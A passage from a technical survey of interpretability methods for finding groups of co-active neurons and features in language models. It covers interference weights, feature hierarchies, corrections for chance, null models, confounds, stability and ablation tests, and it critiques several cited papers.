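Eight of the ten country modules began in the first layer, while the relation modules were mostly in the later layers. This is consistent with the model identifying the subject of a question first and the relation being asked about later. The researchers chose modules partly by their effect on the output, so the success rates don't measure how often an arbitrary group of co-active features would control an answer. A preliminary test with transcoders for the translation languages succeeded only about 27% of the time.

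### Comparisons with the brain

Deng later worked with Zehao Jin on *The Connectome of a Large Language Model*, which examines the overall shape of the co-activation networks among transcoder features in two Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. They report that both models match four properties of networks in the brain's cortex at similar values:

- small-world structure, in which short paths connect most nodes and a node's neighbours are often neighbours of each other
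- communities of densely connected nodes
- a few hubs with far more links than other nodes
- a difference between the pattern of wiring and the pattern of activity

Deng and Jin take this as a sign that learning to predict text pushes a model towards a brain-like organisation.

Some of these properties could come from the way such a network is built. If 50 features are active on one token, all 1,225 pairs among them are counted as firing together. A single token can add a fully connected group of 50 to the network, so a feature's neighbours will often be connected to each other even if the features fire at random. Frequently active features can also become hubs if the pair score doesn't correct for firing rates.

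*A Path Already Walked* (2026) similarly argues that methods borrowed from neuroscience become useful for transformers only after researchers state which graph they analyse, how they project the data onto it, and which null model they use. For feature co-activation, a good null model would shuffle the firings while preserving each feature's firing rate and the number of active features per token. Properties that the shuffled data doesn't reproduce would reflect real dependence between features.

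Even then, the resemblance would be weak evidence of a shared cause, because power grids and social networks are also small worlds and don't work like brains. To show that training produces the structure, researchers would have to compare the model with an untrained one. They also can't determine from the network statistics what any particular group of features does.

### Connections that the model never uses

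A transcoder's weights contain information about direct influence between features, which a co-activation network lacks. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read the residual stream at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For two features, they sum the earlier feature's output weights over the layers before the later feature's layer, then take the inner product of that sum with the later feature's input weights. The result, the virtual weight *V*, measures how strongly the first feature drives the second through the residual stream.

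The difficulty is that millions of features share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions. Almost every pair has some virtual weight, and it can be large even if the two features never fire together. Such a connection has no effect on ordinary text, and researchers call it interference. To filter it out, Ameisen and colleagues multiply the weight by a co-activation statistic:

score = *V* × Σ*a*ᵢ*a*ⱼ / Σ*a*ⱼ

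where *a*ᵢ is the activation of the earlier feature and *a*ⱼ that of the later one, and the sums run over all tokens. They call this the target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA.

Suppose the later feature has activations of 2, 1 and 0 on three tokens. An earlier feature with a virtual weight of 5 that fires only on the third token scores zero. A second earlier feature with a virtual weight of 0.5 and activations of 3, 3 and 0 scores 0.5 × (6 + 3)/3 = 1.5.

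For a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the largest virtual weights led to features with no clear relation to games. Sorting by TWERA put more understandable connections at the top. But TWERA can make a connection with a tiny weight look important. Unlike phi or a *z*-score, it doesn't subtract the joint activity expected by chance, so an earlier feature that is always on gets an inflated score with every later feature. It also misses inhibition, because if one feature reliably prevents another from firing, the two are never active together and the score is zero.

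To see how common unused connections are, Ameisen and colleagues took 1,000 features from a smaller 18-layer model and checked their connections on about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest positive weights, above the 99.9999th percentile, many connected features that never fired together. This is only suggestive, because some of these pairs may fire together too rarely to show up in the sample.

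In a 2026 follow-up, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread), Anthropic researchers looked for more direct evidence. They trained a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters and rewrote it as about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs. They estimated how much each weight changes the model's predictions and, for some weights, measured whether removing the weight makes the predictions better or worse. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so this weight can only make the predictions worse.

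Removing the 70% of weights with the least effect on the predictions raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.1. The researchers describe TWERA as a stand-in for this effect and say the two measures are quite similar. Their results therefore support using co-activation to discard connections that have little effect. However, some harmful weights also have a large effect, so a connection with a high score isn't necessarily useful. Even after filtering, the number of helpful weights appeared to exceed the number of parameters in the original model.

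### Hierarchies from conditional co-activation

Conditional probability can show that one feature is a special case of another, as with Texas and American places. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) uses conditional probabilities to build hierarchies of features from image data with six types of autoencoder.

The graphs link a "parent" feature to a "child" feature if the parent had a high probability of being active when the child was active. Pruning then removed very small groups, features with too many links, and links that longer paths made redundant. The graphs were built from 500,000 images and evaluated on another 500,000. The table gives average results for image vectors from CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions.

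| Type of autoencoder | Features in the hierarchy | Groups of a parent and its children | Features at the third level or deeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with a fixed number of active features | 2,120 | 225 | 80 |
| Features divided into fixed groups | 974 | 168 | 3 |
| Nested dictionaries of increasing size | 1,012 | 99 | 2 |
| Nested limits on the number of active features | 3,341 | 1,372 | 1,147 |
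| Hierarchy built into the design | 6,137 | 361 | 0 |

The sixth type, which selects features one at a time to explain what the previous ones did not, produced no hierarchy on these data. Its training makes similar features less likely to fire together.

The standard autoencoder's features formed sensible groups, although it was not designed to learn a hierarchy. About a third of its features were in the graph, and most parents were more general than their children. Only the version with nested limits regularly produced hierarchies with more than two levels. In one of them, a feature for birds has children for chickens and angels, and the chickens feature has children for roosters, hens and eggs. Another feature groups swimming pools with billiard tables, probably because CLIP learned from captions that use the word "pool" for both.

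Building a hierarchy into the design made parent and child features fire together, but the relationship meant little because the children were usually no more specific than their parents.

Grandien and colleagues also found a "soft" form of absorption, in which a parent can stay active alongside its child but weaken as the child strengthens. A count of joint firings would miss this, so they measured the correlation between the parent's activation and that of its strongest child. The correlation was low for both the standard autoencoder and the built-in hierarchy.

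These graphs probably understate ordinary absorption. If a parent feature never fires when its child does, the conditional probability is zero and the graph omits the pair. The results also come only from images, so a language model's features might form deeper or shallower hierarchies.

### Concepts with several dimensions or products of training

Clusters of features have two competing explanations. The features in a cluster may together represent one concept that takes several numbers to describe. The days of the week are a likely example, since Engels and colleagues found in 2024 that the features for them lie on a circle. Alternatively, the clusters may come from the dictionary, because it has too few features or because the sparsity penalty divides the activations arbitrarily.

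The clusters that Clarke and colleagues found can support either explanation. The mixtures of "some of" and "all of" behave like positions along a scale, as expected if the model represents quantity as a continuous value. But the clusters shrink in wider dictionaries, and Clarke and colleagues conclude that they may occur mainly in small ones. The image experiments also support the training explanation, since dictionaries trained on the same CLIP vectors ranged from having no hierarchy to having one with thousands of features.

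The shrinking clusters are weaker evidence than they seem. A small dictionary might represent a circle with a few broad, overlapping features that often fire together. A large dictionary could give each short stretch of the circle its own feature. Those features would rarely fire together, so the cluster would disappear even though the circle in the model had not changed. Bhalla and colleagues can still detect this kind of concept because their Ising model also measures which features tend not to fire together.

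Dictionaries can also fail to separate concepts that combine freely. Clarke and colleagues cite toy experiments by Anders and colleagues in which autoencoders trained only on such combinations learned the combinations instead of their parts. If a model represents colour and shape separately, for example, a dictionary might still learn one feature for red squares and another for blue circles. These features would look like independent concepts in a co-activation search.

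Training several dictionaries of different sizes and types on the same activations can help show whether clusters come from the model or from dictionary training. If the clusters all describe the same few directions in the model, the structure probably belongs to the model, even if the individual features differ. If the directions change with each dictionary, dictionary training is the more likely explanation.

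In late layers, many transcoder features closely match a single neuron, so researchers can also compare features with neurons. If two such features fire together and their matching neurons do too, dictionary training can't have created the link. For this check, each feature must match its neuron in inputs as well as outputs. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined features in Gemma 3 4B that write almost the same vector as a neuron, and found that the cosine similarity between the feature's input direction and the neuron's ranged from 0.30 to 1.00. A feature at the low end may fire on quite different text from the neuron it resembles.

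## Checking that a group is real

A search for groups usually returns some even when the data contain none. It makes sense to start with checks that need only the recorded activations and leave interventions until last, because each intervention requires running the model again.

### Chance among 105 billion pairs

If two frequently active neurons fire independently, their *z*-score exceeds 3 about once in 740 cases. Llama-3.1-8B has 105 billion pairs of neurons, so about 140 million of them would pass a threshold of *z* = 3 by chance.

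The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the risk of even one accidental pair at 5%, we would accept only pairs with a chance probability below 4.8 × 10⁻¹³, or a *z*-score of about 7.1. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. As *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) explains, it limits the expected share of false discoveries among the accepted results instead of the probability of any false discovery. It ranks the *m* pairs from the least to the most probable under chance, finds the last rank *k* at which the probability is at most

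*q* × *k*/*m*

and accepts every pair up to that rank. With *q* at 5% and a million accepted pairs, the cut would be at *z* = 4.9, and we would expect about 50,000 of the million to be accidental. The standard guarantee assumes that the tests are independent or positively related in a particular way, which is hard to verify when so many pairs share a neuron.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows how skipping a correction can produce false positives. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond. The paper deliberately repeats the mistake with BERT, a language model, after giving it random weights. Without a correction, several components of its activations correlated significantly with whether a film review was positive. These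 correlations were weak and, according to the paper, would probably not remain significant after a correction.

For rare units, the *z*-score is misleading. Suppose two units each fire about 316 times in ten million inputs. We would expect 0.01 joint firings by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.1, so two joint firings give a *z*-score of about 20. That would be practically impossible on a bell curve, but small counts roughly follow a Poisson distribution, which gives two joint firings a probability of 0.01²/2, or one in 20,000. The table shows how many accidental pairs we would find if all 105 billion pairs had this expected count.

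| Joint firings required | *z*-score at that count | Accidental pairs expected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 billion |
| 2 | 20 | 5 million |
| 3 | 30 | 17,000 |
| 4 | 40 | 43 |
| 5 | 50 | 0.1 |

A minimum of five joint firings therefore solves the problem for these units, but not for every pair. If the expected count is 0.3, a pair needs 11 joint firings to keep the expected number of accidental pairs below 0.1. Calculating the Poisson probability for each pair and applying the correction to it is safer than using the same two limits for all pairs, as Shilov and colleagues do.

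Correlations of raw activations have a similar problem, because the number of accidental pairs rises steeply as the threshold falls. With 100,000 independent tokens, we would expect one or two accidental pairs in Llama above a correlation of 0.021, about 22,000 above 0.016, and 82 million above 0.010. *Large Scale Correlation Screening* (2011) describes this as a phase transition, where the number of discoveries rises sharply below a critical threshold even if all the variables are uncorrelated. *Foundational principles for large scale inference* (2015) adds that the false positive rate jumps from almost 0 to 1.

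According to *Spectral Correlation Hub Screening of Multivariate Time Series* (2014), the critical threshold is lower when there are more samples or fewer variables, and when we search only for variables with several strong partners. A unit is unlikely to have five strong partners by chance, so a search for groups can accept somewhat weaker correlations than a search for single pairs.

Another approach compares each candidate with an artificial one. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) uses "knockoffs", synthetic copies of features that have the same correlations with one another as the originals but no connection of their own with the task. A feature counts as a discovery only if it is clearly more useful than its copy for predicting the labels. The paper reports 129 discoveries with a false discovery rate of 10%. This rate is guaranteed only on average over many repetitions,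 so this list could contain more than 13 false positives, although the paper interprets 10% as a maximum. The method tests single features against labelled data and would need changes to test pairs.

### Null models

The calculations above assume independent inputs and simple distributions. A null model replaces these assumptions with altered data that lack the structure we are looking for. We run the whole search, including the clustering, on the altered data and see which groups turn up.

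The choice of what to shuffle determines which explanation we can rule out.

| What we shuffle | What stays the same | What the comparison can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Each unit's activations across all inputs | The unit's firing rate | Coincidence |
| Each unit's activations within each document | Its firing rate in each document | A shared preference for certain documents |
| Each unit's activations among occurrences of the same token | Its firing rate on each token | A shared response to single words |
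| The ends of the links in the finished graph | Each unit's number of links | Groups that only reflect a few well-connected units |

Suppose a text of a million tokens contains the word "an" 2,000 times, and two neurons each fire on a random half of these and nowhere else. They fire together about 500 times. Shuffling one neuron's activations across all tokens gives one joint firing on average, so the link looks extremely strong. Shuffling them only among the occurrences of "an" gives about 500, the same as the observed count. The neurons respond to the same word, but we have no evidence that they are connected in any other way.

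A real group can therefore fail a test against a strict null model. If the six neurons that promote words beginning with a vowel simply responded to every "an", they would fail the comparison within token types, even though they jointly affect the prediction. It is best to report which shuffles a group passes, because failing one narrows down the explanation without proving that the group isn't real.

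Full shuffles also break up runs of activity, so they underestimate how much joint counts vary by chance when activations persist from token to token. One can instead shift each unit's activations by a random number of positions, wrapping from the end back to the start, which keeps most runs intact.

The last shuffle in the table repeatedly picks two links in the graph, such as A–B and C–D, and replaces them with A–D and C–B, so each unit keeps the same number of links. If the rewired graph has communities as strong as the original, the original communities are not evidence of structure beyond the number of links per unit. But because this test starts from the existing links, it can't detect links that come from a shared topic or a badly chosen threshold.

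To turn shuffles into a probability, we can compare the best group in the real data with the best group in each shuffled data set. If *b* of *N* shuffles produce a best score at least as high as the real one, the estimated probability is

(1 + *b*) / (1 + *N*)

so even a perfect result with 99 shuffles can't go below 0.01. Using the maximum from each shuffle also accounts for the number of groups we searched. Counting the pairs on ten million top-five lists takes about an hour and a half on one processor core, so 99 recounts take about six days, or a little over two hours on 64 cores.

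Scaling the score can also change the result of this check. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) uses the same comparison of maxima to find features whose average activation differs between two labelled sets of inputs. It compares the raw differences because dividing them by each feature's standard deviation made the scores larger under random labels than under the real ones.

Another kind of null model changes the network instead of the data. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the same analysis on a network with the same architecture but random weights. Its neurons can fire together because their random input weights point in similar directions, so a co-activation pattern is not evidence of learning if it is equally strong in the random network. The paper argues that the harder false positives are effects that are large compared with chance but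 not compared with a random network. It also suggests narrower comparisons, such as resetting a single block or using a partly trained version of the model.

### Confounds

A link between two units can remain after a correction for chance and still come from something uninteresting that affects both. The usual causes are the current token, its position, the topic of the text and the overall level of activity.

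Changes in overall activity are easy to overlook because they affect every pair at once. Suppose each unit has a 10% chance of firing on half of all tokens and a 2% chance on the other half, with units otherwise independent. Each unit then fires on 6% of tokens, so if we assumed full independence, we would expect a pair to fire together 3,600 times in a million tokens. The actual number is about 5,200, which gives a *z*-score of 28. Every pair would appear strongly linked, and clustering might return one enormous group.

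We can correct for this by dividing the inputs into strata, such as tokens with many and with few active units, and calculating the expected count separately in each:

expected count = Σ *c*₁ₛ × *c*₂ₛ / *T*ₛ

Here *T*ₛ is the number of inputs in stratum *s*, and *c*₁ₛ and *c*₂ₛ are the numbers of those inputs on which each of the two units fires. In this example, the expected joint firings are 5,000 in one stratum and 200 in the other, and their total equals the actual count of 5,200. The same formula works when the strata are document types, position ranges or individual tokens. For raw activations, we can subtract each unit's average within a stratum before computing correlations.

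This correction matters most for neurons that fire on most tokens. *Darkness Visible* (2026) examines seven "consensus neurons", five of which fire on 81% to 91% of tokens. Two of them, with firing rates of 88.4% and 91.4%, would fire together on 81% of tokens even if they were independent. More of the seven also tend to be active when the text is more predictable. The model's top prediction before the MLP block has an average probability of 24.9% when all seven are active, compared with 5.7% when none are. The paper reports that token frequency does not explain this relationship. Neurons could therefore still fire together more often than expected, even after correcting for firing rates and token frequency, because they all respond to predictable text.

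The function of these neurons could also be to track predictability, in which case controlling for it would remove the finding. Statistics can show that a third variable accounts for a link, but whether the link is still interesting depends on what we want to know.

### Stability

Repeating the search on new documents is an easy way to catch coincidences that earlier checks missed. In the example with 0.01 expected joint firings, about five million unrelated pairs fire together at least twice. If we record another ten million inputs and again require two joint firings, only about 260 of those pairs will pass. The new text has to come from different documents, because neighbouring tokens often share the same coincidence. Real pairs that rarely fire together will also often fail, so this check is most useful for groups with many joint firings.

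*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) measured how the amount of text affects the stability of a search for "Rosetta neurons", which behave alike in different models. The paper matched neurons between Pythia-6.9B and OPT-6.7B, repeating the search with between 1,000 and 100 million tokens and comparing the neurons found at each size with those found at the previous one. The overlap grew with the amount of text, and the paper used ten million tokens as a compromise between stability and computation. Plotting overlap against recording length in the same way would show whether a recording is long enough to find groups.

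Next, we can vary choices that should not matter much, such as the random seed of the clustering algorithm and the exact threshold for a link. To compare two divisions of the same units into groups, researchers often use the adjusted Rand index. It counts the pairs of units that share a group. If *p* pairs share a group in the first division, *q* in the second, and *a* in both, and there are *N* pairs in total, the index is

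(*a* − *pq*/*N*) / ((*p* + *q*)/2 − *pq*/*N*)

The adjusted Rand index is 1 for identical divisions and about 0 for unrelated ones. Suppose one run divides twelve neurons into two groups of six, and another gives the same groups except that one neuron has switched. Here *p* is 30, *q* is 31, *a* is 25 and *N* is 66, so the index is 0.66. The unadjusted Rand index, which is the share of pairs on which the two divisions agree, would be 0.83. The unadjusted index is useless for a whole model because nearly all of the 105 billion pairs are in different groups in any division, and so count as agreement.

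The adjusted index still gives large groups too much influence. A group of 128 neurons contains 8,128 pairs, while a group of six contains 15, so the index can be high even if none of the small groups reappear. It also requires each neuron to belong to exactly one group. For small or overlapping groups, a more informative measure is the Jaccard similarity between each group and its closest match in the other run. If a group of six reappears with two extra neurons, the similarity is 6/8, or 0.75.

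Changing the resolution is supposed to change the size of the groups, so we shouldn't expect the whole division to stay the same.

Stability also doesn't rule out confounds. A group caused by the marker at the start of every text will reappear with every seed and in every new sample.

### What ablation can show

The checks so far can show that units reliably fire together. To test whether the model depends on the group, researchers switch it off and compare the drop in performance with the drop from switching off other groups of the same size.

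The comparison groups have to be similar in other ways too. When Shilov and colleagues removed six random neurons instead of the six for "an", most predictions barely changed. Random neurons are an easy baseline to beat, since most neurons are inactive or unimportant at any given token. Their shuffled groups are a much stricter comparison because they consist of influential neurons from the same layers. It is generally best to match the groups by layer, by how often the members fire and by how much each one matters alone, so that the remaining difference depends on which neurons are together.

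Researchers also have to decide what to put in place of the removed activations. A neuron with activation *h* on an input adds *hw* to the residual stream, where *w* is a fixed vector. Zero ablation replaces *h* with zero, which changes the stream by −*hw*. Mean ablation replaces *h* with the neuron's average activation *h̄*, which changes the stream by (*h̄* − *h*)*w*. If the neuron averages 5, always stays close to that, and is at 5.1 on this input, zero ablation subtracts 5.1*w* but mean ablation subtracts only 0.1*w*. Almost all of the damage from zero ablation would come from removing a constant that carries no information about the input. The two methods give almost the same result for a neuron that is at 3 on this input and nearly always at zero otherwise, so the choice matters most for neurons that are always active.

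Mean ablation can still produce combinations of activations that never occur in the model. A third option is to copy the whole group's activations from another input, which keeps the combination realistic. Copying each neuron's activation from a separate input would then show whether it matters that the neurons vary together.

Removing a group tests whether it is necessary, and removing everything else tests whether it is sufficient. The two results can differ. Suppose a model's output is 1 when at least one of two neurons is active and 0 when both are removed. Each neuron is then sufficient but not necessary, because the other can produce the same output alone.

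| Relationship | Remove A | Remove B | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either neuron is enough | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Both neurons are needed | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Each contributes half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The last column is the output with both neurons, minus the output without A, minus the output without B, plus the output with neither. If either neuron is enough to produce the effect, removing one at a time changes nothing, which would suggest that both are useless. If both are needed, removing either one eliminates the effect, so the same test would make each look responsible for all of it.

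Removing the whole group avoids the first mistake only if no other part of the network can compensate for its loss. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this compensation the "hydra effect" and argues that redundancy is a deeper problem than false positives, because several different explanations can each pass a causal test. A group that is sufficient for a prediction may therefore be one of many sufficient groups.

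Ideally, we would test every combination of a group's members to see how they depend on each other. Six neurons have 64 combinations, as in the experiment on the "an" group, but 42 neurons have over four trillion. A practical shortcut is to remove each member in turn, then keep each member alone. Including the full and the empty group, this takes 86 runs per prompt for 42 neurons. It finds members that are critical or sufficient by themselves, but misses pairs whose members can replace each other but not the rest of the group.

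### Hedonic neurons

In *Hedonic Neurons*, Chowdhury, Nijasure and colleagues (2026) build groups from the interaction in the table above, instead of finding them by co-activation and testing them afterwards. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B to score how well a document matches a search query, and studied the resulting models. They ablated a neuron by resetting its weights to their values before fine-tuning, so the tests concern only what fine-tuning added.

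The name comes from hedonic games, a branch of game theory about how people form groups when they care who else is in them. Here, the pair score takes the place of preferences:

1. Estimate the interaction of each pair of neurons in a layer. Measuring all of them directly would take too many ablations, so the method uses second derivatives.
2. Draw many random groups of 2 to 10 neurons. For each neuron, find the sampled group in which its three best partners score highest, and link the neuron to those partners.
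3. Look for a set of neurons that are connected through these links and have no links to neurons outside the set. Make this set a "coalition", remove it, and repeat with the remaining neurons.

A second version replaces the interaction with a score that takes less compute. The score is high if two neurons' activations are correlated but their output vectors point in different directions. The table shows the results for ranking documents by relevance with Llama. The third column is the drop in ranking quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, after resetting a group. The last column shows how closely a group's average activation follows the best-matching standard search statistic, such as the share of query words in the document.

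| Method | Average interaction of pairs | Drop in ranking quality | Match with a search statistic (*R*²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random groups | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| *k*-means | −0.13 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Hierarchical clustering | −0.09 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Coalitions from correlations | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Coalitions from ablation | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

The coalitions clearly do better, but the comparison of average interactions is partly circular because the coalition method selects pairs for their interaction. The groups found by the clustering methods may still be real despite their negative values. For neurons that raise the score, a negative interaction indicates redundancy, as expected when neurons with similar activations do the same job. The six neurons for "an" would look bad on this measure. Chowdhury and colleagues describe a positive value as a joint effect larger than the sum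 of the separate effects, but by their own formula it is smaller. If both neurons are needed, removing either one lowers the score by 1, and removing both also lowers it by 1, not 2. For neurons that lower the score, all the signs are reversed.

More seriously, the published definition implies that the interaction between any two neurons in the same layer is exactly zero. It measures the score as a weighted sum of the residual stream directly after the layer. Each neuron adds its own vector to that stream, so resetting one changes the score by the same amount whether or not the other is reset. The reported values must depend on a nonlinear step that the formula leaves out, perhaps a normalisation before the score.

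The drop in ranking quality is better evidence, but differences in group size complicate the comparison with the clustering methods. Those methods produced groups of about 20 to 45 neurons, while the coalitions ranged from pairs to one group of more than 150 neurons in each layer. Resetting random groups of the same sizes as the coalitions lowered ranking quality only a seventh as much as resetting the coalitions. To show whether the grouping itself adds anything, the random groups would also need to match the coalitions in how much each neuron matters alone.

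### The case of rare-token neurons

Whether a group looks real can depend heavily on the test, as a series of 2025 papers on how models predict rare words shows. In May, *Emergent Specialization* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2025) replaced each last-layer MLP neuron's activation with its average and measured how much the model's loss on rare tokens changed. A small share of neurons, 1.7% in Pythia-410M, affected this loss far more than the rest. Some raised the probability of rare tokens and others lowered it.

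The paper concludes that these neurons form a coordinated group. It reports an average cosine similarity of 0.41 between their activations, compared with 0.03 for random neurons. But the correlations its appendix gives for groups of 50 neurons are much lower.

| Model | Neurons that raise rare tokens | Neurons that lower rare tokens | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.028 | 0.045 | 0.011 |
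| Pythia-410M | 0.036 | 0.052 | 0.007 |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.017 | 0.019 | 0.017 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.036 | 0.016 | −0.007 |

One possible reason for the difference is that these neurons are usually active, which raises their cosine similarity but not their correlation. The correlations are higher than for random neurons in three of the five models, but not clearly so in GPT-2 Small or GPT-2 Large. Small correlations can still add up. If every pair in a group of 50 had a correlation of 0.052, the group's main component would have 3.5 times the variance of a single neuron. The appendix therefore supports weak coordination in some models. It doesn't support the paper's further claim that these neurons tend not to fire when others do, because their correlations with other neurons are all within 0.006 of zero.

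*No Clustering, No Routing* (Liu, 2025) found that the influential neurons do not form distinct clusters. Liu linked neurons whose activations had a correlation above 0.1 or below −0.1 across 1,000 contexts, then ran the Louvain algorithm 100 times and kept the division with the highest modularity. Liu did the same with 100 random groups of equal size. In Pythia-410M, the two groups of influential neurons had modularities of 0.05 and 0.03, compared with 0.04 for random groups. In GPT-2 XL, the modularities were 0.11 and 0.07, compared with 0.09. None of the differences was significant (*p*-values from 0.42 to 0.84).

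The controls are good, but they test a narrower claim than the one in the title. Modularity within a set of neurons shows whether the set divides into smaller clusters. If all the influential neurons fired together perfectly, every link among them would be equally strong and the highest possible modularity would be zero. The result therefore doesn't contradict the claim that they form one coordinated group. Testing that claim would require a graph that also includes other neurons. The threshold of 0.1 is also well above the average correlations in the May paper, so the graph may leave out most of the weak coordination reported there.

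Another paper from the same month, *Distributed Specialization* by Liu, Wang and Li, measured links by mutual information, which also captures nonlinear relationships, and used a stricter definition of rare tokens. This time, the influential neurons had higher modularity than random groups in all five models, at 0.27 to 0.39 compared with 0.15 to 0.19. The difference was statistically significant only in Pythia-2.8B, and the paper again concludes that the neurons are distributed rather than clustered. (The text and the table disagree about which smaller Pythia models were involved.)

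That conclusion is too strong. A difference that isn't significant in one model is not evidence of no difference, and here the difference is in the same direction in all five. If higher and lower modularity were equally likely and the models were independent, all five would differ in this direction one time in 32. The results are at least as consistent with some clustering as with none. The random groups had modularities of 0.04 to 0.09 in one September paper and 0.15 to 0.19 in the other, so the values depend heavily on how the graph is built.

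All three papers choose the neurons by removing them one at a time, which could miss neurons that can compensate for each other's loss. Removing the chosen neurons together and comparing the effect with the sum of their separate effects would test much more directly whether they work as a group.
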